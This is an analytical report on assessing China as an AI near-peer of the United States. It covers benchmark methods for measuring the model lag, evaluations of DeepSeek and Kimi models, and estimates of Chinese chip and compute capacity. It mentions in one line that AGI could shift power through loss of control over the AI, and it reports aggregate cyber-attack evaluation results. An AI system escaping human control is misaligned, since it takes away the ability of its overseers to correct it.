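# How analysts assess an authoritarian near-peer with advanced AI, and what it means for the American lead

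## The rival, the rivalry and the question analysts are asked

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and since the late 2010s American governments have treated the gap between them as a matter of national security. Officials and legislators want to know what happens if China, still under one-party rule, matches or nearly matches the United States. Analysts in think tanks, intelligence agencies and the armed forces try to answer that question. Part of their work is measurement, such as comparing models and counting chips, but they must also judge the aims of China's secretive leadership and how the two governments will respond to each other.

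### Where "near-peer" comes from

In American defence planning, a near-peer is a state close enough to the leading power in overall strength to contest it, though not equal in every respect. The Pentagon official Ryan Henry called China a near-peer in February 2006, when he presented that year's Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of military strategy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he was worried about China's "offensive systems" and its intentions towards Taiwan, and the review recommended more naval forces in the Pacific and more long-range strike weapons. The comparison was then between armed forces, but by 2021 American intelligence agencies were describing China as increasingly a near-peer in economic and technological terms as well.

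Some commentators object to the term "near-peer". RealClearWorld's *China Is No Longer a "Near-Peer" Competitor With U.S.* (2023) objected that it implies a state with similar capabilities that never quite reaches equal footing. The newsletter Vermilion China's *Forget "Near-Peer Adversary"* argued for dropping it because it understates China and flatters Russia, Iran and North Korea. Both objections matter for AI, because analysts should find out whether China is behind, level or ahead in a given technology without assuming the answer from the label.

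The term "near-peer" is less common in current official usage than its popularity suggests. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released that December, uses "near-peers" once, in a passage on trade. It says that America's relationship with China began as one between a rich economy and a very poor one and has become one between near-peers. The comparison covers economic weight, not armies or AI. The document also does not call China authoritarian. In it, the White House seeks good relations with countries whose systems differ from America's and says it does not want to impose democracy on them. Scott Anderson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, saw a break with the two previous strategies, which had centred on competition between major powers. Trivium China's *Washington reframes competition with China in latest national security strategy*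 (2025) argues that Washington now presents the contest as economic and technological, and no longer as a clash of political systems.

AI still matters in the strategy. The White House wants American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", to set the world's direction, and it wants research spending to preserve the American advantage in military uses of AI. But an analyst who writes about an "authoritarian near-peer" in AI is combining two ideas that the administration's strategy does not connect.

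### Why China and not Russia

In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and the rulers face no independent courts or press. Russia fits that description as well as China does. But by an "authoritarian near-peer" in AI, analysts mean China, because only China combines authoritarian control with capable AI laboratories and an industrial base large enough to support them.

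Several Chinese companies build models that compete with the best American ones. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Russia's AI developers, chiefly the bank Sber and the search company Yandex, have not been serious contenders at that level.

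The difference in industrial scale is just as wide. China's economy is roughly eight times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. According to the White House's strategy, China now exports nearly four times as much to low-income countries as to the United States, and has used its trade surpluses to lend perhaps $1.3 trillion to its trading partners. According to the same strategy, America's European allies alone are stronger than Russia by almost every measure of hard power except nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it dangerous but does not provide the chips, electricity and engineers that large AI models require.

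State control separates China from countries such as France and Britain, which have their own AI laboratories and elected governments. In December 2025 President Trump signalled that the American chipmaker Nvidia could sell Chinese buyers its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its best. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the US Commerce Department reportedly issued licences to some Chinese firms. Yet by late May 2026 no H200 had reportedly reached China, because the Chinese Communist Party was restricting purchases. The US government also restricts what its companies may sell, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued publicly against those limits. A Chinese executive would find it much harder to campaign against the Party's restrictions.

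### Models, compute and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date. Kimi K3 placed third in mid-July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. A statement that China "has a frontier model" that was true in July could therefore be doubtful by September.

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running the model takes more compute for every question it answers and every task it carries out. A country short of chips can therefore do fewer large training runs and serve fewer users. This is why the United States uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries, as its main tool against Chinese AI.

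An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter such a model, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. DeepSeek published the weights of its best-known model, R1, so American companies can use it as freely as Chinese ones. When the best model is open-weight, a country can benefit from using it without owning it.

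Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed threshold. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd for the research organisation RAND, includes superhuman ability in the term and calls the threshold "potentially unknowable". CNAS also allows that AGI might arrive gradually, with no observable moment of arrival. If so, the popular question of which country gets there first may have no clear answer, even afterwards.

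### The rivalry since 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national AI plan that called for the country to draw level with the leading nations by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many in Washington read the plan as a challenge. The following year Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that on current trends China could overtake it as the world leader in AI within a decade.

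For a while that warning seemed exaggerated. American companies dominated the wave of chatbots that began in late 2022, and the US government had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China that October. For RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) consulted technologists, officials and scholars and found a consensus that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance. They still included a scenario in which Huawei, Baidu and a state-backed academy in Beijing made a surprise breakthrough.

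A shock came in January 2025 from a startup, DeepSeek. Its R1 model was cheaper than comparable American models and close enough to them in ability that stock markets fell around the world. R1 undermined the belief that chip controls and American talent guaranteed the United States a comfortable lead, though it did not put China ahead.

AI then reached the leaders' agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but the results were slight. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails". Nobody signed anything. American accounts of the meeting are hard to reconcile. Trump said that the H200 chip had come up, while his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls had not been discussed. China announced a dialogue on AI, and Washington at first issued no matching statement.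 One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* attributed Beijing's interest to fear that American firms might build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more, with the two sides agreeing on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue to meet in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese state agency wrote only of a dialogue on artificial intelligence, its risks and its benefits (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides would share testing methods but continue to compete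 (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met a third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting that made no progress on the dispute over AI chips.

### A chain of six questions

RAND has worked since December 2023 on how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Nobody can give advice on that without taking a view of China, and a view of China breaks down into smaller questions, each leaning on the ones before it:

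1. How large is the gap between Chinese and American AI?
2. Will it last?
3. What does the Chinese leadership want from AI?
4. What does authoritarian rule change, in building AI and in using it?
5. What does a lead in AI buy in wealth, military strength and influence?
6. How does each side react to what the other does?

Only the size of the gap can be measured more or less directly, because anyone with access can run Chinese and American models through the same tests. Summaries of the gap still vary. In May 2026 Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). The same month, CSIS put the American lead at months, not years. By September Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University was calling the gap "narrow and fragile". These statements conflict less than they seem to, since a few months can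 be a substantial lead in a field that moves this fast, but each on its own would give a reader a very different impression of the gap.

To judge whether the gap will last, analysts can estimate chip stocks and rates of improvement, but they can only forecast how long those trends will hold. Assessing China's aims is almost entirely a matter of judgement. CNAS examined them from four perspectives and concluded that the truth was a messy and still-developing mixture of all four. Researchers can document signs of the political system's effects, such as the blocked H200 purchases, but they have no democratic China for comparison.

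CNAS names five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. It warns that none of these is automatic, because a state would have to put AGI to work on valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Reactions are the hardest to assess because they can change the answers to the earlier questions. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. If Beijing took such preparations seriously, it might well change its own aims and pace.

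Suppose an alarming conclusion needs a particular answer to all six questions, and an analyst is 80 per cent confident of each, given the ones before. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. Measuring the gap carefully does not make a guess about Beijing's intentions more reliable. Some studies assume some of the answers, as CNAS does when it stipulates that AGI is imminent or already here. That is a reasonable way to study the consequences, provided nobody later quotes the findings as a prediction.

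### Three broad positions

Much of the American national security establishment believes that the lead is vital and at risk. The 2021 commission took this view, and the 2025 White House strategy comes close to it, treating economic and technological preeminence as the surest way to prevent a major war. The position holds only if the lead is small enough to lose and AI is powerful enough for the loss to matter. Evidence that the lead is that small has grown since DeepSeek, but the claim that AI is that powerful is more often asserted than demonstrated.

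A different group accepts that the contest is real but thinks it will be decided by diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy, a government or an army. Pavel and colleagues reported an early version of this view in 2023, in which the Americans would make the breakthroughs while China might do better at fitting existing AI into its workflows and weapons. Their experts' doubts about Chinese laboratories look less secure now that a Chinese model has ranked third in the world, though a high ranking is not the same as an original advance. The argument about diffusion does not depend on those doubts, because if models on both sides are nearly equal, the side that uses them better gains more.

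Sceptics go further and regard the race as largely an American idea, with Silicon Valley and Washington assuming that China shares their ambitions. CNAS partly supports them, finding that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". But it also sees AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing, and still wants to keep American technology out of Chinese AI development. Official Chinese statements are also mixed. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned at length that AI could threaten China's political and ideological security, while the country's top leaders were calling for faster development and technological self-reliance.

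An analyst can believe both that adoption matters most and that Americans exaggerate the race, but where China puts its scarce compute would help to distinguish the two positions. If Beijing concentrated its best chips in one or two laboratories for the largest possible training runs, the sceptics' view would be much harder to defend. The case for watching adoption would be stronger if it kept spreading them among factories, hospitals and ministries.

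## Measuring how far ahead American models are

When DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, estimates of how far it trailed the best American models differed by a factor of almost four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's own test results implied about two, and yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got 2.2 months from a commercial index. The estimates use different sets of tests, and many public arguments about the American lead are also disagreements over which tests to use.

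### Points, votes and months

The quickest way to state a gap is as a difference in test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the leading model, at 60. The firm's index runs from 0 to 100 and combines several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Analysts can compare scores without data on older models, but a one-point gap doesn't always represent the same difference in ability. If both models already solve nearly every task, their scores will be close even if their abilities differ greatly, and what a point represents also changes whenever the testers change the tests.

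Models can be compared without an answer key by asking users which answer they prefer. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings reflect what people like in ordinary use, on questions that no developer can see in advance. But voters also reward style, and few of them can judge an answer to a hard physics problem.

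The zero on Arena's rating scale is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so only differences between ratings have a meaning. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1503 and the best Chinese model 1464. A lead of 39 points implies that the American model wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes, or about 56 per cent. Researchers at Stanford University put the lead at 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1464, but that percentage depends on the choice of zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000 the lead would grow to 8.4 per cent, though the American model would still win 56 per cent of the votes.

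Lag is the most useful measure for policy because export controls and chip factories are also planned in months and years. Measuring it requires a record of older models on the same scale, and analysts have to say which lag they mean. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability that the laggard has today. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. Nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking gap, so they will understate how long the laggard still needs if its progress slows and overstate it if its progress speeds up.

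### How CAISI turns test results into a lag

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST describes it as a key element in efforts to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI is therefore not neutral, but it publishes its method, so outsiders can see where it relies on judgement. The fullest account is in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company.

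CAISI first chooses a set of benchmarks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to the set in advance rather than picking benchmarks by their results. It runs the models with the same agent software and the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It then records whether each model succeeded at each task in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each task.

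To get from the grid to a measure of ability, CAISI borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An examiner can compare pupils who sat different papers only by knowing how hard each question was, and the best evidence of that is how other pupils fared on it. The theory estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In CAISI's version each model i has one number for ability, θi, and each task j has one number for difficulty, δj. The chance that the model solves the task is

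pij = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θi − δj), where θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty. So a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ1 − θ2). A single number, θ1 − θ2, can therefore express the gap between the two models on any task.

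A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones that link new models to their predecessors. CAISI weighted each subject area equally, and each benchmark equally within its area. It reports ability in points, and a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

In the last step, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It counts a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from its own country. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance, in months, between the Chinese models and American models of the same ability.

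GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points in the DeepSeek evaluation and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to one and it would solve the task about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

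The 14-fold figure applies to single tasks and will look too large when compared with benchmark averages. On PortBench, a software test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 4.5 times DeepSeek's. One reason for the smaller ratio is that a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, and the tasks that both models solve or that neither can solve bring the two averages closer together.

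A more serious weakness is that the method gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall but to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. At the time, GPT-5.2 was six months old and Opus 4.6 was four months old. A Chinese model can therefore lag by different amounts on different tasks, and a headline figure is an average of those lags.

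### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was both eight months and two months behind

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five subject areas. Two used tasks that were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. These were PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 46% |
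| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the other three. Overall, it matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report used a different selection of tests, on which V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

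DeepSeek's scores were genuine, and CAISI reproduced the one on GPQA-Diamond. The dispute is over which tests to run. Developers everywhere publish results on the benchmarks that suit them, and models also tend to do better on public tests because the questions, or close copies of them, end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models in general eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Whether a test is public does not fully explain DeepSeek's results, since it did worst on CTF-Archive, which is public. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate models that score above 95 per cent.

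CAISI's estimate also depends on which tests it included and how it weighted them. It gave abstract reasoning, measured by one benchmark, as much weight as mathematics, measured by three. DeepSeek was weak in abstract reasoning and nearly level in mathematics, so weighting every benchmark equally would have produced a smaller gap. By July, CAISI's published results no longer included abstract reasoning, and its May and July figures are not strictly comparable. Eight months is still the better estimate of general ability, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them were secret. DeepSeek's two-month figure mainly describes how well its model did on the tests the company reported.

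Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured the gap over a longer period than CAISI. Its Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but adds a parameter for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. That average uses data through December 2025. The eight-month lag CAISI found for DeepSeek is therefore typical. CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 is also consistent with Epoch AI's findings. On cyber and software tasks, CAISI found the model weaker than GPT-5 and also weaker than Opus 4, which was almost six months old at the time.

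Readers often confuse that seven-month average with another Epoch figure. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and includes open-weight American ones. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index, which Epoch likens to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so points don't convert into months at a fixed rate.

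### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued this more fully in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the conventional estimate of six to eight months no longer held and that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

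K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind two American models, but beat both in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It cost 95 cents per index task, against $2.75 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Dean Ball of OpenAI accepted that distillation could not explain how good K3 was.

The "weeks" figure can be reconstructed from index scores and release dates. K3's score fell between those of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before. American models therefore passed K3's level sometime between those two releases, which gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

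Other scales gave longer lags. scaling01 used the first available results to calculate a preliminary score for K3 on Epoch's index, which placed it between two OpenAI models released in February and March, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, based on an index that Artificial Analysis introduced later to track models over time.

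Moonshot's own results are another example of the selection problem. The company published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent. None of the 35 tested cyber ability, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics.

The British and American governments supplied the missing cyber results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from entry to goal, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. In the other test, models tried to exploit 41 known software flaws. The strongest American models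 achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did not achieve it in any.

K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks a month earlier but had reached only step 11 in the simulated network. The two institutes called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their tests, and K3's place on their chart of overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark. The simulated network also had no defenders. Still, the differences of zero against 20 and one against six or seven are too large for these limits to explain.

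Fedasiuk was right that K3 broke with the old pattern, since even the longest of these estimates, about five months, is shorter than Epoch's average of seven. "Caught up" was an accurate description for front-end coding and for the everyday office and programming work that dominated the Artificial Analysis index, but not for advanced mathematics or for cyber operations, a field governments care a good deal about.

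### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the change of index

Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave it 55 points on version 4.3 of the company's index, three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on this index before. (Moonshot had promised the weights for early November.) Four days later, Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4.3 with version 5, and K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, though neither model had changed.

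In the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised three more. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now made up 60 per cent of the total. The firm had begun this shift in September, when it gave more weight to such tests "to prevent gaming" and removed GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models had no room left to improve (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3.1 Pro still led all models on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a computer's command line. But it scored 34 per cent on a new test of scientific research tasks, against 63 for the best American model, and 37 per cent on a revised exam of expert knowledge and reasoning, against 68.

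Version 5 is probably the better guide to general ability, because developers cannot tune their models to questions they have not seen. It also defines ability differently, and science now makes up a quarter of the total. An analyst interested in routine programming could reasonably prefer the older version.

American companies released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65 points on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above the company's previous flagship, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. K3.1 Pro scored 46 or 47 on version 5, which is the score to compare with these, so it trails Fable 5.2 by 18 or 19 points. Using its October score of 55 would wrongly reduce the gap to ten. On 4 December,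 EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) used the right score for K3.1 Pro but put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading models, which had been true in October, before Fable 5.2 existed.

| Scale and date | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Leading American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3, 23 October | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 3 points |
| Intelligence Index 5, 27 October | 46 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 12 points |
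| Intelligence Index 5 and 5.0.1, early December | 46–47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 18–19 points |
| Progress Index 1, 3 December | 337 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | 31 points, or 93 days |

The last row comes from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to keep a continuous scale over time. Artificial Analysis defines it as an item response theory estimate, which puts it in the same family as CAISI's and Epoch's measures. Raschka found that the first American model to reach K3.1 Pro's score of 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before 3 December. The best available single figure for the current lag is about three months, though CAISI's method might well give a longer one, as it did for DeepSeek.

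Even this figure depends heavily on the day it is calculated. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and another 29 days passed before Raschka did the calculation. Fable 5.2 came out in between and added about six points to the score gap, but it did not lengthen the lag, which is counted from the day an American model first passed K3.1 Pro's level. A score gap therefore jumps when the leader releases a model, while a lag grows by a day every day and drops when the laggard releases one. If Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule in late July, K3 was about 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro's weights appeared and cut the lag to 64 days.

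Opinion swings with these releases, in China too. DoNews' October column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* described two months in which Chinese developers were quiet, OpenAI and Anthropic released one model after another, and Chinese readers asked whether their own developers were finished. When K3.1 Pro appeared, the columnist announced that China was back. Analysts can guard against these swings by averaging the lag over a year or more, as Epoch does, or by comparing trend lines, though a trend line will be slow to show a real change of pace.

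K3.1 Pro's standing also depends on who is judging. Agent Arena ranks models by how real working sessions turn out, using signs such as users' complaints, corrections and failed commands. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro came 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions, but first among open-weight models. The United States trails in open-weight models. Its best, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December by Raschka's count, which put it almost three months behind K3.1 Pro.

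### Unreleased models and unequal tests

All these figures depend on what companies choose to release. Raschka points out that American laboratories may have reached a given score privately before releasing a model that achieves it. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. On the exploit benchmark that the British and American institutes later used to test K3, CAISI recorded 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead over GLM-5.2 on that test, from about 19 points to about 36.

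Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 argues that American laboratories test theirs for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the true lead. The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. K3.1 Pro went on sale as an online service 12 days before its weights came out, and counting from the earlier date cuts its lag at launch from 64 days to 52.

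Unequal testing can make the American lead look larger or smaller than it is. CAISI runs the American models with their outer safety filters switched off when it measures ability, so that refusals do not lower their scores. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but ordinary customers cannot buy that version. For the Chinese models, CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on servers it rents, where a poor setup could lower their scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. A fixed token budget also disadvantages models that need more text to reach an answer, and K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals, according to scaling01.

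A tester can catch some of these faults by first reproducing a result the developer has published. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 on two public benchmarks before it relied on its own figures. If an evaluation of a Chinese model lacks this check, part of the reported gap may come from how the testers ran the model.

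## Estimating the rival's computing power

Test results show what Chinese models can do now. To judge what Chinese developers could train next year, and how many people they could serve, analysts also need to know how much compute China has. No public register lists its AI chips, so analysts add up the chips from four sources: those made in China, those imported legally, those smuggled in, and those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

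In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria added up the four sources for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the fullest public estimate, and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100.

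The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic and doesn't account for memory or software. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it moves data in and out of memory so quickly that Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
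| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be correct only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the individual ranges are partly guesswork, and Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burnt out, so the wider range is a sensible precaution.

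Two checks support the central figure. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two compared notes only afterwards. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the speaker meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If the speaker meant 8-bit operations, it is about 0.8 million.

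### Chinese-made chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip output from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Most advanced AI chips need HBM, and China makes very little of it.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
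| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

(The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8 of one.) Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes one chip for every four of Nvidia's, but its chips provide under 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

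Memory currently limits Huawei's AI chip production more than processors do. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

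Epoch splits that gap into memory supply and compute per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 to one. By 2028 the memory ratio should fall to 11 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should rise to about 9, leaving a gap of about 100 to one. Chipmaking machines then become the main obstacle. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

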